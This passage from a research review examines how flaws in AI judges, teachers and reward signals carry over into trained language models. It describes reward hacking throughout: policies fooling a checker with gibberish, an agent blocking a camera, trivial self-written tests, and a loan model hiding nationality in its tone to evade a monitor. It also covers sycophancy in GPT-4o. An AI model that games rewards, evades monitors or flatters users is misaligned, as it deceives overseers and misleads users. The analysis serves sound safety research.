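To measure this, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, gave teachers a known fault. The task was to score eight items, such as products that match a search, and return a list with an entry for each. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers to end the list after the seventh item about 20 per cent of the time. The students came from four model families, and before distillation they made this mistake at most once in 808 samples. They then trained for 42 steps under one of two objectives, which compare the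 student's probabilities $\pi_S$ with the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$ for the next token $v$:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

Each objective reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its early endings. Yet forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points on average, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in every family. Li and colleagues found the same difference for a repeated item and for two errors in database queries.

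The gap arises because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, while forward KL uses the teacher's. In the usual form of reverse-KL distillation, the student writes a token and the teacher scores it, so a student that almost never ends the list early almost never receives a score for doing so. With forward KL, the researchers sampled a token from the teacher at each position in the student's answer and trained the student to predict it. After the seventh item, that token ended the list one time in five.

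Let $p$ be the student's probability of ending the list early and $q$ the teacher's. Li and colleagues derive how fast training moves the student's log-odds of the error:

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\big(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p\big) \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

Here $\text{logit}\,p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\eta$ is the size of the training steps. For a teacher with $q$ = 20 per cent, the formulas give these speeds, in multiples of $\eta$:

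| Student's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

At the start, forward KL pushes nearly fifty times harder, and the difference shrinks as the student begins to make the mistake.

An intervention by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept reverse KL but scaled its gradient up to forward KL's size at the single decision after the seventh item, without changing the gradient's direction or anything at other positions. The student then picked up the error in every run, in both teacher-student pairs they tested. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that reverse KL took smaller steps overall.

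*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor $p$ found in distillation also appears in a variant of GRPO, which moves each token's score in proportion to the probability the policy already gives it. This is why a checker that rewarded the word "python" had no effect on the planted-error model that never wrote it. Forward KL avoids this limit because it trains the student on the teacher's own choices.

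### Delay, not immunity

Reverse KL has the same end point as forward KL, so a longer run can still pass on the error. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached the teacher's error rate, while the other five stayed near zero. This all-or-nothing pattern doesn't follow from the smooth equation. Li and colleagues say the equation predicts the direction and the end point but not the speed.

A student is much more vulnerable to a teacher's error if it already makes that error. Under reverse KL, Qwen3 students that made the error at least 0.11 per cent of the time before training reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 steps, but one that started at 0.05 per cent did not. A developer would need thousands of samples to tell a rate of 0.11 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent.

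A student can also learn a teacher's error along with a useful correction. Li and colleagues built a student that often ran on past the eighth item of a list but never stopped early. Training it under reverse KL with a teacher that sometimes stopped early fixed the overrun, but made the student stop early in about 9 per cent of samples. A teacher without that fault fixed the overrun just as well and did not introduce early stopping. Some training methods also extrapolate, pushing the student beyond the teacher in the direction of the teacher's behaviour. With strong extrapolation, the share of lists that one student ended early rose from about 1 per cent to nearly half, more than twice the teacher's rate.

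The error was easy to miss because developers often test a model by having it always choose its most probable token. Under that test, the Qwen3 students' lists stayed almost perfect even when their sampled lists ended early as often as the teacher's. Reverse KL still looks like the safer choice for short runs. On the shopping and database tasks, for each student that had the error after forward-KL training, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL student that was about as good or better and made the error far less often. But they tested only errors that come down to a single decision. In a much longer maths run, students trained with reverse KL adopted teacher phrases they had never used before.

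### What the teacher's grades weigh

Even without a planted fault, token grades mix advice about the task with the teacher's style. Fang and colleagues compared a teacher's and a student's log-probabilities on about 11.3 million tokens of maths answers. The average gap was 1.23 for style tokens, such as linking words and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical ones. Because the gap sets the strength of the update, a word like "therefore" can get a stronger update than a number.

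These are averages per token, and mathematical tokens were about eight times as common as style tokens. Multiplying them by the token counts suggests that mathematics still received roughly twice as much in total as style did. Fang and colleagues' alternative sets the size of each update from the student's own changes since pretraining and uses the teacher only to check the update's direction. It scored 7.8 to 10.4 points above plain on-policy distillation. But it only lowered the ratio of style to mathematics from 3.5 to 3.1, so less weight on style probably explains just part of the gain.

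Armandpour and colleagues tested whether token grades point towards correct answers. They sampled many continuations from points in a student's answer to estimate which next token most often led to success, then compared the direction favoured by those estimates with the direction of the teacher's grades. A score of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. For Qwen3-1.7B on a reading test, the average was 0.058 for attempts that ended wrong and 0.001 for attempts that ended right. By this measure, teachers' grades were more useful on failed attempts, but even there most of the signal had little to do with success.

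Advice that works for the teacher can also be wrong for the student. Suppose that at some point in a proof the student can choose a long calculation, which it completes correctly 60 per cent of the time, or a shortcut, which it completes correctly 30 per cent of the time. If it chooses each half the time, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time. A teacher that handles the shortcut easily may choose it 80 per cent of the time, and a student that copies this preference succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove that a small move towards the teacher at a given point changes the student's expected reward by the covariance between the teacher's grade and the student's own chance of success after each choice. If the covariance is negative, the move makes the student worse at the task.

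Their remedy restores the check on whether the final answer is right. When it is right, they give more weight to the grades that encourage its tokens, and when it is wrong, to the grades that discourage them. This beat plain on-policy distillation by an average of 3.5 and 2.4 points in maths for two sizes of student model, and by 1.6 points in programming. The method needs an answer key or a test suite, so it provides richer feedback only on tasks where answers can already be checked.

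### Written critiques as token targets

Distillation can also train a model on a written critique. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The student writes an answer, and a judge writes comments on it. A teacher, which may be a copy of the student, reads the comments and predicts each next token. The student trains to match those predictions without seeing the comments. The judge needs to supply only text, so developers can use a judge whose token probabilities they can't access.

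This passes on more than the critique, because the student also copies whatever phrasing and formatting the teacher happens to favour. Moeini and colleagues therefore compare the teacher's probability for a token before reading the comments, $P_0$, with its probability afterwards, $P_1$:

$$S(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_1(v)-P_0(v)}{1-P_0(v)} & \text{if } P_1(v) \ge P_0(v) \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_1(v)-P_0(v)}{P_0(v)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

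The score measures how far the comments moved the token's probability towards 1 or 0, as a share of the distance available. A rise from 0.40 to 0.60 scores 0.33, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 0.01. A plain ratio would rank the second change higher because the probability doubled. The student's target is its own probability for each token multiplied by $\exp(\beta S(v))$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the comments don't change the teacher's predictions, the target equals the student's own probabilities, and the teacher's habits have no effect.

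Because the target multiplies the student's own probabilities, it can't introduce tokens that the student almost never writes. Moeini and colleagues get around this limit, as forward KL does, by also training on answers that the teacher writes after reading the comments. They report better results than two earlier methods on trivia, science and tool-use tasks. The correction removes preferences that the comments didn't cause, but a judge's mistake in the comments changes the teacher's predictions and so enters the target.

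### What width explains

In Li and colleagues' experiments, both groups of students got feedback on every token from the same teachers. One group picked up the planted error within 42 steps and the other didn't, so the number of values per attempt can't explain the difference. Narrow feedback doesn't prevent errors from passing on either, since the order of eight scores was enough to pass on a preference for an animal.

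Whether a policy learns a judge's errors depends more on whether it already produces the faulty behaviour or sees examples of it in training, and on whether the errors correlate with something training can change, than on how detailed the feedback is. More detailed feedback can make an error's effect more specific. A token grade can target the one decision that ends a list too early, whereas a single score for the whole answer mixes an error about that decision with the effects of everything else in the answer.

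Finer readings of a judge can also pass on preferences that a coarse verdict would hide. In the closest test of this, Magistrali and colleagues prompted a judge with a preference and read its judgments in two ways. The students picked up the preference when the labels came from the judge's probabilities, but mostly did not when the judge named its choice in text. The two versions also differed in how many sequences the judge compared and in whether the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's reading, so the finer reading may not be the whole reason.

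## What judged feedback gains over outcome checks

Developers accept a judge's errors because they expect its feedback to produce a better policy than an outcome check would, or to let them train a policy for tasks that have no outcome check. To find out whether it does, they need to grade the trained policy with something other than the training judge, because that judge would also give credit for any trick the policy learned from its feedback.

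### Matching answers to a key

Even with an answer key, a program or a model has to decide whether an answer matches it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Widely used rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected an average of 14 per cent of correct ones across four sets of maths problems. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. On a more varied set of science questions, the rule-based checker that the researchers used in training rejected 53 per cent of correct answers.

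They then added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which compared each answer the rules rejected with the key and could accept it. They tried an off-the-shelf reasoning model, a version of it that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 correct verdicts, and general-verifier, which another group had trained for this job. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO with each set-up. The second column of the table shows how many wrongly rejected maths answers each model recovered in a test on fixed answers. The other columns give the trained policy's percentage score, on six maths benchmarks for the two maths training sets and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, for the science set.

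| Checker in training | Answers recovered | Maths (DeepscaleR) | Maths (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and off-the-shelf model | 49% | 57.3 | | |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 62% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 86% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate at checking fixed answers but worse as a source of reward for training. After about 450 steps on the first maths set, the policy learned to pass by answering with a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish. The training reward jumped, while the reward from GPT-4o, which compared the same answers with the key, fell steeply. The table understates the damage because its maths scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

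Huang and colleagues warn that model-based checkers are easy to hack, particularly after fine-tuning, but in their own results the fine-tuned general-verifier beat the rules on all three training sets. A checker's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trained. The off-the-shelf model recovered far fewer answers than general-verifier but trained an equally good policy.

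They also attached 13 kinds of bogus answer to 471 problems. Answers that opened by claiming to be correct fooled the off-the-shelf model 21.7 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 35.0 per cent. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1 per cent or less of the main kinds. When they trained a policy with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The Meta and Yale study found the opposite pattern, with policies severely hacking the judges that didn't reason, but those judges had no answer key. Comparing two short answers needs little reasoning, and a written chain of reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. xVerify's larger size may also have helped.

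Every checker in these experiments returned only a pass or a fail, so richer feedback can't explain the gain of two to four points. The gain came from accepting correct answers in unusual forms. More computation didn't close the gap between the rules and the off-the-shelf model, because the policy learns nothing from a problem whose answers the rules can't parse, however often it comes up.

A later study, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combined answer keys with finer feedback on questions about images, where a program can check only some parts of an answer. Each question had its own rubric. Where a criterion had a definite answer, a model only extracted the relevant value and a program checked it, and a judge ruled on the rest. On 15 benchmarks, this consistently beat training on the final answer alone. The reported improvement of 4.7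 points is over the model before training, so the margin over answer checks is probably smaller. Because the method uses a program instead of the judge wherever possible, it supports the case for detailed feedback more than the case for judges.

### Tasks without a key

In medicine and open-ended science, the alternatives to a rubric are a cruder judgement or no reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared these options, using Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts, based on a reference answer. In the best-performing version, the judge read the rubric and gave a single score out of ten. In the main alternative, the judge gave a score out of ten after reading only the question and the answer.

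On HealthBench, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 31 per cent higher than the one trained on plain marks, but GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final grader. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the gain was at most 7 per cent. Huang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 36.4 per cent on that test, and a 7 per cent gain on a score near that is two or three points. The grader may not explain the whole difference between the two gains, because a multiple-choice test also gives less credit for a fuller answer.

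A smaller experiment separates the ingredients. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
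| Mark out of ten, judge sees a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The paper concludes that even its weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the margin is 0.3 points. What appears to be the same recipe scores 35.9 per cent in this comparison and 37.2 in another, so a 0.3-point difference is too small to show an improvement. The 12-point gain from a plain mark to the best rubric is much too large to be explained by this variation.

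All five judged signals in the table gave the policy one mark out of ten per answer, and the improvement came from what the judge had read before marking. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion preserves more of the judge's detail, but it generally did a little worse than letting the judge give a single mark.

A rubric also helped the weakest judge most. With Qwen-7B as the judge, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, while with the 14-billion-parameter version the score rose only from 24.9 to 25.0. In the same paper, judges chose between about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size chose correctly more often with a rubric.

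Later trials used a different model for the final grade. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges favoured the trained policy when they graded with the rubric, but the original model when they graded without it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a rival company, grade the policy every 20 steps. On the harder part of HealthBench, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 over the last third of the run, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72. On a set of research questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Some of the early gain was real by Claude's grading, but a developer who trusted GPT-4o-mini's scores would have kept training well past the peak.

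*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which a Gemini model scored answers to 402 prompts that each made several requests, using about seven criteria per prompt. Judging cost about $12. The researchers then tested the trained model on IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as avoiding commas. Scores held or rose on eight of its nine types of instruction, and the largest gain was 4.5 points. Answers also became a third shorter, so training on a judge's scores doesn't always lengthen them.

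### Where the gain comes from

Judged feedback gains mostly by making more tasks usable for training. In medicine, outcome checks provide nothing to train on. Even for maths problems with answer keys, a model that reads answers more flexibly than fixed rules makes more of the problems usable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a study in which training with answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone. This is what we'd expect if the gain comes from coverage, because each kind of feedback supplies tasks that the other can't.

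The evidence that finer ranking helps is weaker. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training on the full list of criteria gave 37.2 per cent on HealthBench, against 34.9 with only the essential criteria, so the longer list helped somewhat. Weighting the criteria did not help, as removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often help in choosing among finished solutions, but that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning because step scores are noisier and easier to hack.

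It is harder to tell from these trials whether graded feedback saves attempts, because they compare policies at the end of a run or at their best checkpoint, not by how many attempts each needed to reach the same score. The largest saving in an experiment came when Clay and colleagues tested a single competition problem and gave the judge the worked solution. Savings that large need feedback that is both detailed and accurate, and without a solution, a judge's feedback may be inaccurate.

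### Rewarding any route that passes

Outcome checks also have a drawback that these benchmark scores don't measure. They reward any method that reaches the right result, including methods the developers would reject if they saw them. A judge that looks at each step can withhold credit from a bad one, so some researchers prefer judged feedback for safety reasons even where a reliable outcome check exists.

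Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in a 2022 post for Ought, a research organisation. They distinguish systems trained end to end on results from systems built out of steps that people understand and supervise. Engineers had no earlier telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and its parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI on the same basis for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results arrive too late to train on. They also argue that a sufficiently capable system trained on a measured outcome will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

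Ought concedes in its post that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it has beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on the post suggests using scarce human effort to specify the outcome better instead. The planted-error experiments partly support this objection, since a small share of true outcome checks rescued several runs. The objection fails where nobody can specify the outcome, as with much policy advice.

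### Approval without seeing the result

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the argument into a training method, and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that come after it. That is how a policy learns plans, and also how it learns an early step that disables a later check. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, credits a step only with its own reward:

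$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the step taken, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the step will be later without seeing what happens next. The policy can still follow long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The simplest test of MONA uses a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in a second box. If that takes 15 extra moves, the net gain is 0.85, and ordinary training credits part of that gain to the moves that block the camera. Under MONA, those moves receive only the small penalty and whatever approval the overseer gives, and an overseer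 who wants one box delivered has no reason to approve them.

This also distinguishes MONA from potential-based shaping, which adds dense feedback without changing which policy is best. In the grid, the best policy for the outcome reward blocks the camera, so potential-based shaping would preserve that fault.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for a neural network trained on this task, taken from data that the DeepMind team released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

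Two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial test cases, such as ones that all had the same output, and then a program that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests, although both models were trained with the same feedback.

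In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The task was designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The policy from ordinary training never set off the monitor, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy dropped sharply, while MONA's didn't change. The monitor probably didn't cause the policy to hide nationality, because the policy still hid it in one run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

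### The price of approval

The lower reward is partly intended. A loan policy based only on cash flow can be right about 70 per cent of the time, while one that covertly uses nationality can be right every time, so judging by outcomes alone would favour the second. But the restriction also excludes good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance would have discouraged it. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered weak enough for monitoring and patching to work.

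A realistic overseer has greater drawbacks than an ideal one. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with small classifiers that learned to predict whether a move led to the intended behaviour or to the hack. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the low success rate to too little training. An agent that mostly fails has had little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

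How the overseer forms its opinion matters as much as how accurate it is. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its result was used as the approval for the first step. The model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone swayed the frozen copy too and the copy's better decisions raised the approval. Better-informed feedback made the policy less safe here because the extra information came from the outcome, which the method was meant to keep out.

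MONA also leaves the overseer's biases in place, so the policy can still learn them. It blocks hacks that need two or more steps, but an agent can exploit a liking for length or flattery in one. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix sycophancy, and prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current step. In the programming test, the agent could still have cheated in a single step by writing a program that looks up the expected outputs. A developer who moves from outcome checks to step-by-step approval gives up some performance for protection against multi-step plans nobody endorsed.

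## Judge errors traced in released models

Researchers who plant an error in a checker know what to look for in the trained policy. With a released model, the search usually starts when somebody notices an odd habit, and the developer then goes back through the training to find its cause. The most detailed published account of such a search is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### The goblin case

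After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

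Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed it to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per reply under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instruction explains some of that difference, but not why the mentions increased from one model to the next.

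OpenAI then examined the rewards, using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

This is close to the reward gap that, in theory, drives training. Because both sets of outputs answered the same task, the topic can't explain the gap. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of datasets, and the outputs may have differed in more than one word. If the answers that mentioned goblins were also more playful, a reward that correctly favoured playfulness would produce the same audit result. Training would still have made the word more common, since all the tokens in an answer share its advantage.

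OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the score. Playfulness has no answer key, so it most likely came from a judge or a trained reward model, but this is an inference.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. A rare word's rate changes this way if training shifts its log-odds by about the same amount in both settings. For example, if the rate with the instruction rose from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, the rate without it would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. Most users would hardly notice the second change in a single conversation, but it adds up to many more mentions of goblins across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

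The habit could also spread through reused text. Developers often reuse a model's outputs from reinforcement learning in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such data can pick up the habit without receiving the faulty score, much as students in the distillation experiments learned an error from tokens the teacher chose.

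OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed at once, so OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions there that suppresses the words but doesn't change the model's weights.

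This case has the best evidence of the released-model cases because OpenAI had the training outputs and the individual reward signals, and checked the reward directly. The evidence is weakest on what caused the spread to other contexts, where OpenAI says only that it "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Some other reward could also have favoured creatures outside Nerdy. Figures from a model trained from the start without the reward and the contaminated data would settle much of this, but OpenAI gives none.

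### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

In the best-known case, which did not involve an AI judge, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

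OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

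Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. As an invented example, suppose the old mix of rewards scored a frank reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrowed the gap by 0.08. With any one change, the frank reply still scores 0.12 higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to favor flattery, as the theory of sycophancy predicts. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights.

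The tests before launch missed the problem for several reasons:

- OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

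OpenAI went with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it approved the update partly on the same kind of signal that had helped to train it. The trial therefore had the same weakness as re-testing a policy with the judge that trained it.

The update certainly changed the model, because the previous version behaved better. The reward's role is less clear, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI describes its account of their roles as an "early assessment". OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was OpenAI's first use of an additional reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down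 clicks and called including them "risky". OpenAI wrote in its first post that it was already using this feedback to teach its models, so the separate reward may have been newer than the data.

If OpenAI's account is right, the error came through a very narrow signal, a single click from a person.

### Overused words and the people who rate answers

Outsiders can't audit a company's reward signals, so they have to infer them from the model's behaviour. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward have tried this with the words that chatbots overuse. For their first study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 such words that had spiked for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did.

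The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the pretraining data is an unlikely source. A collection of texts from different varieties of English did not support the popular theory that the words came from the dialects of the people who rated answers, such as Nigerian English.

Two further tests concerned human feedback. ChatGPT's versions of the abstracts were slightly less predictable than the human originals for Llama 2-Base, which has had no feedback training, but clearly more predictable for Llama 2-Chat, which has. Feedback training might have caused the difference, but so might the chat model's other fine-tuning, and the difference might reflect features of AI text other than the words it overuses. In the second test, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. Overall they showed no significant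 preference, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with AI.

A second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better design. Llama 3.2-3B comes in a Base version and an Instruct version, and the Instruct version has gone through preference training with DPO. Both continued the same 9,853 abstracts from their midpoints, and the researchers counted words:

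| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words means one or two occurrences, so the largest percentage rises are very imprecise. "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar. The general pattern is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the people who wrote the abstracts.

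To test whether raters would reward these words, the researchers built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, about 90 per cent of them from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They then excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

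Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their simple test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and it gives the same 52.4 per cent. The test statistic they report for it implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which chance could easily produce. The very small p-value they report for this model comes from comparing 52.4 per cent with zero instead of 50.

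The preference also looks too weak to explain the size of the change. A 52.4 to 47.6 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 in log-odds. In the idealised theory of preference training, this gap multiplies the frequency of a rare feature by about $\exp(0.1\beta)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimises for reward. At $\beta = 10$, a word becomes about 2.6 times as common. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would require a $\beta$ of about 35. The abstracts also differed in many words at once, so the gap for any single word is probably smaller. On pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest rise in Instruct, raters chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time.

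Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences than these participants, or instruction tuning may have contributed. Juzek and Ward consider the second explanation unlikely and cite work on bold type and emoji showing that subtle differences in preference data produced large differences in behaviour. They also suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to check than content. Their two studies make human feedback a plausible cause of overused words, but the link is much weaker than in the goblin case.

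### What developers say about judged rewards

Some developers describe their precautions against this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score steps or only final answers, because it had observed that a policy can hack them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken more resources and complicated the process. The team instead used answer keys, test suites and format rules. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also preferred rules "wherever possible" and called them resistant to manipulation. In the planted-error experiments, however, policies thoroughly exploited simple rules, which shows that this resistance depends on the rule.

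For general requests, which have no key, DeepSeek did use a reward model, and its training data came from an AI judge. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, and 66,000 pairs went into the dataset. The team took several precautions against familiar biases:

- The judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.
- Preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset.
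- The judge had to write its own answer before assessing the others, a step that in Zhou's experiments on maths problems removed most false positives.

In one DeepSeek training run, the reward model's score rose while the policy's results on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. The programming tests are independent of the reward model, so the decline was probably real, but it doesn't show which answers the reward model overrated. Training on chat requests might also have weakened the policy's programming even if every score had been accurate. Human ratings of the chat answers would have distinguished this explanation from errors in the reward model.

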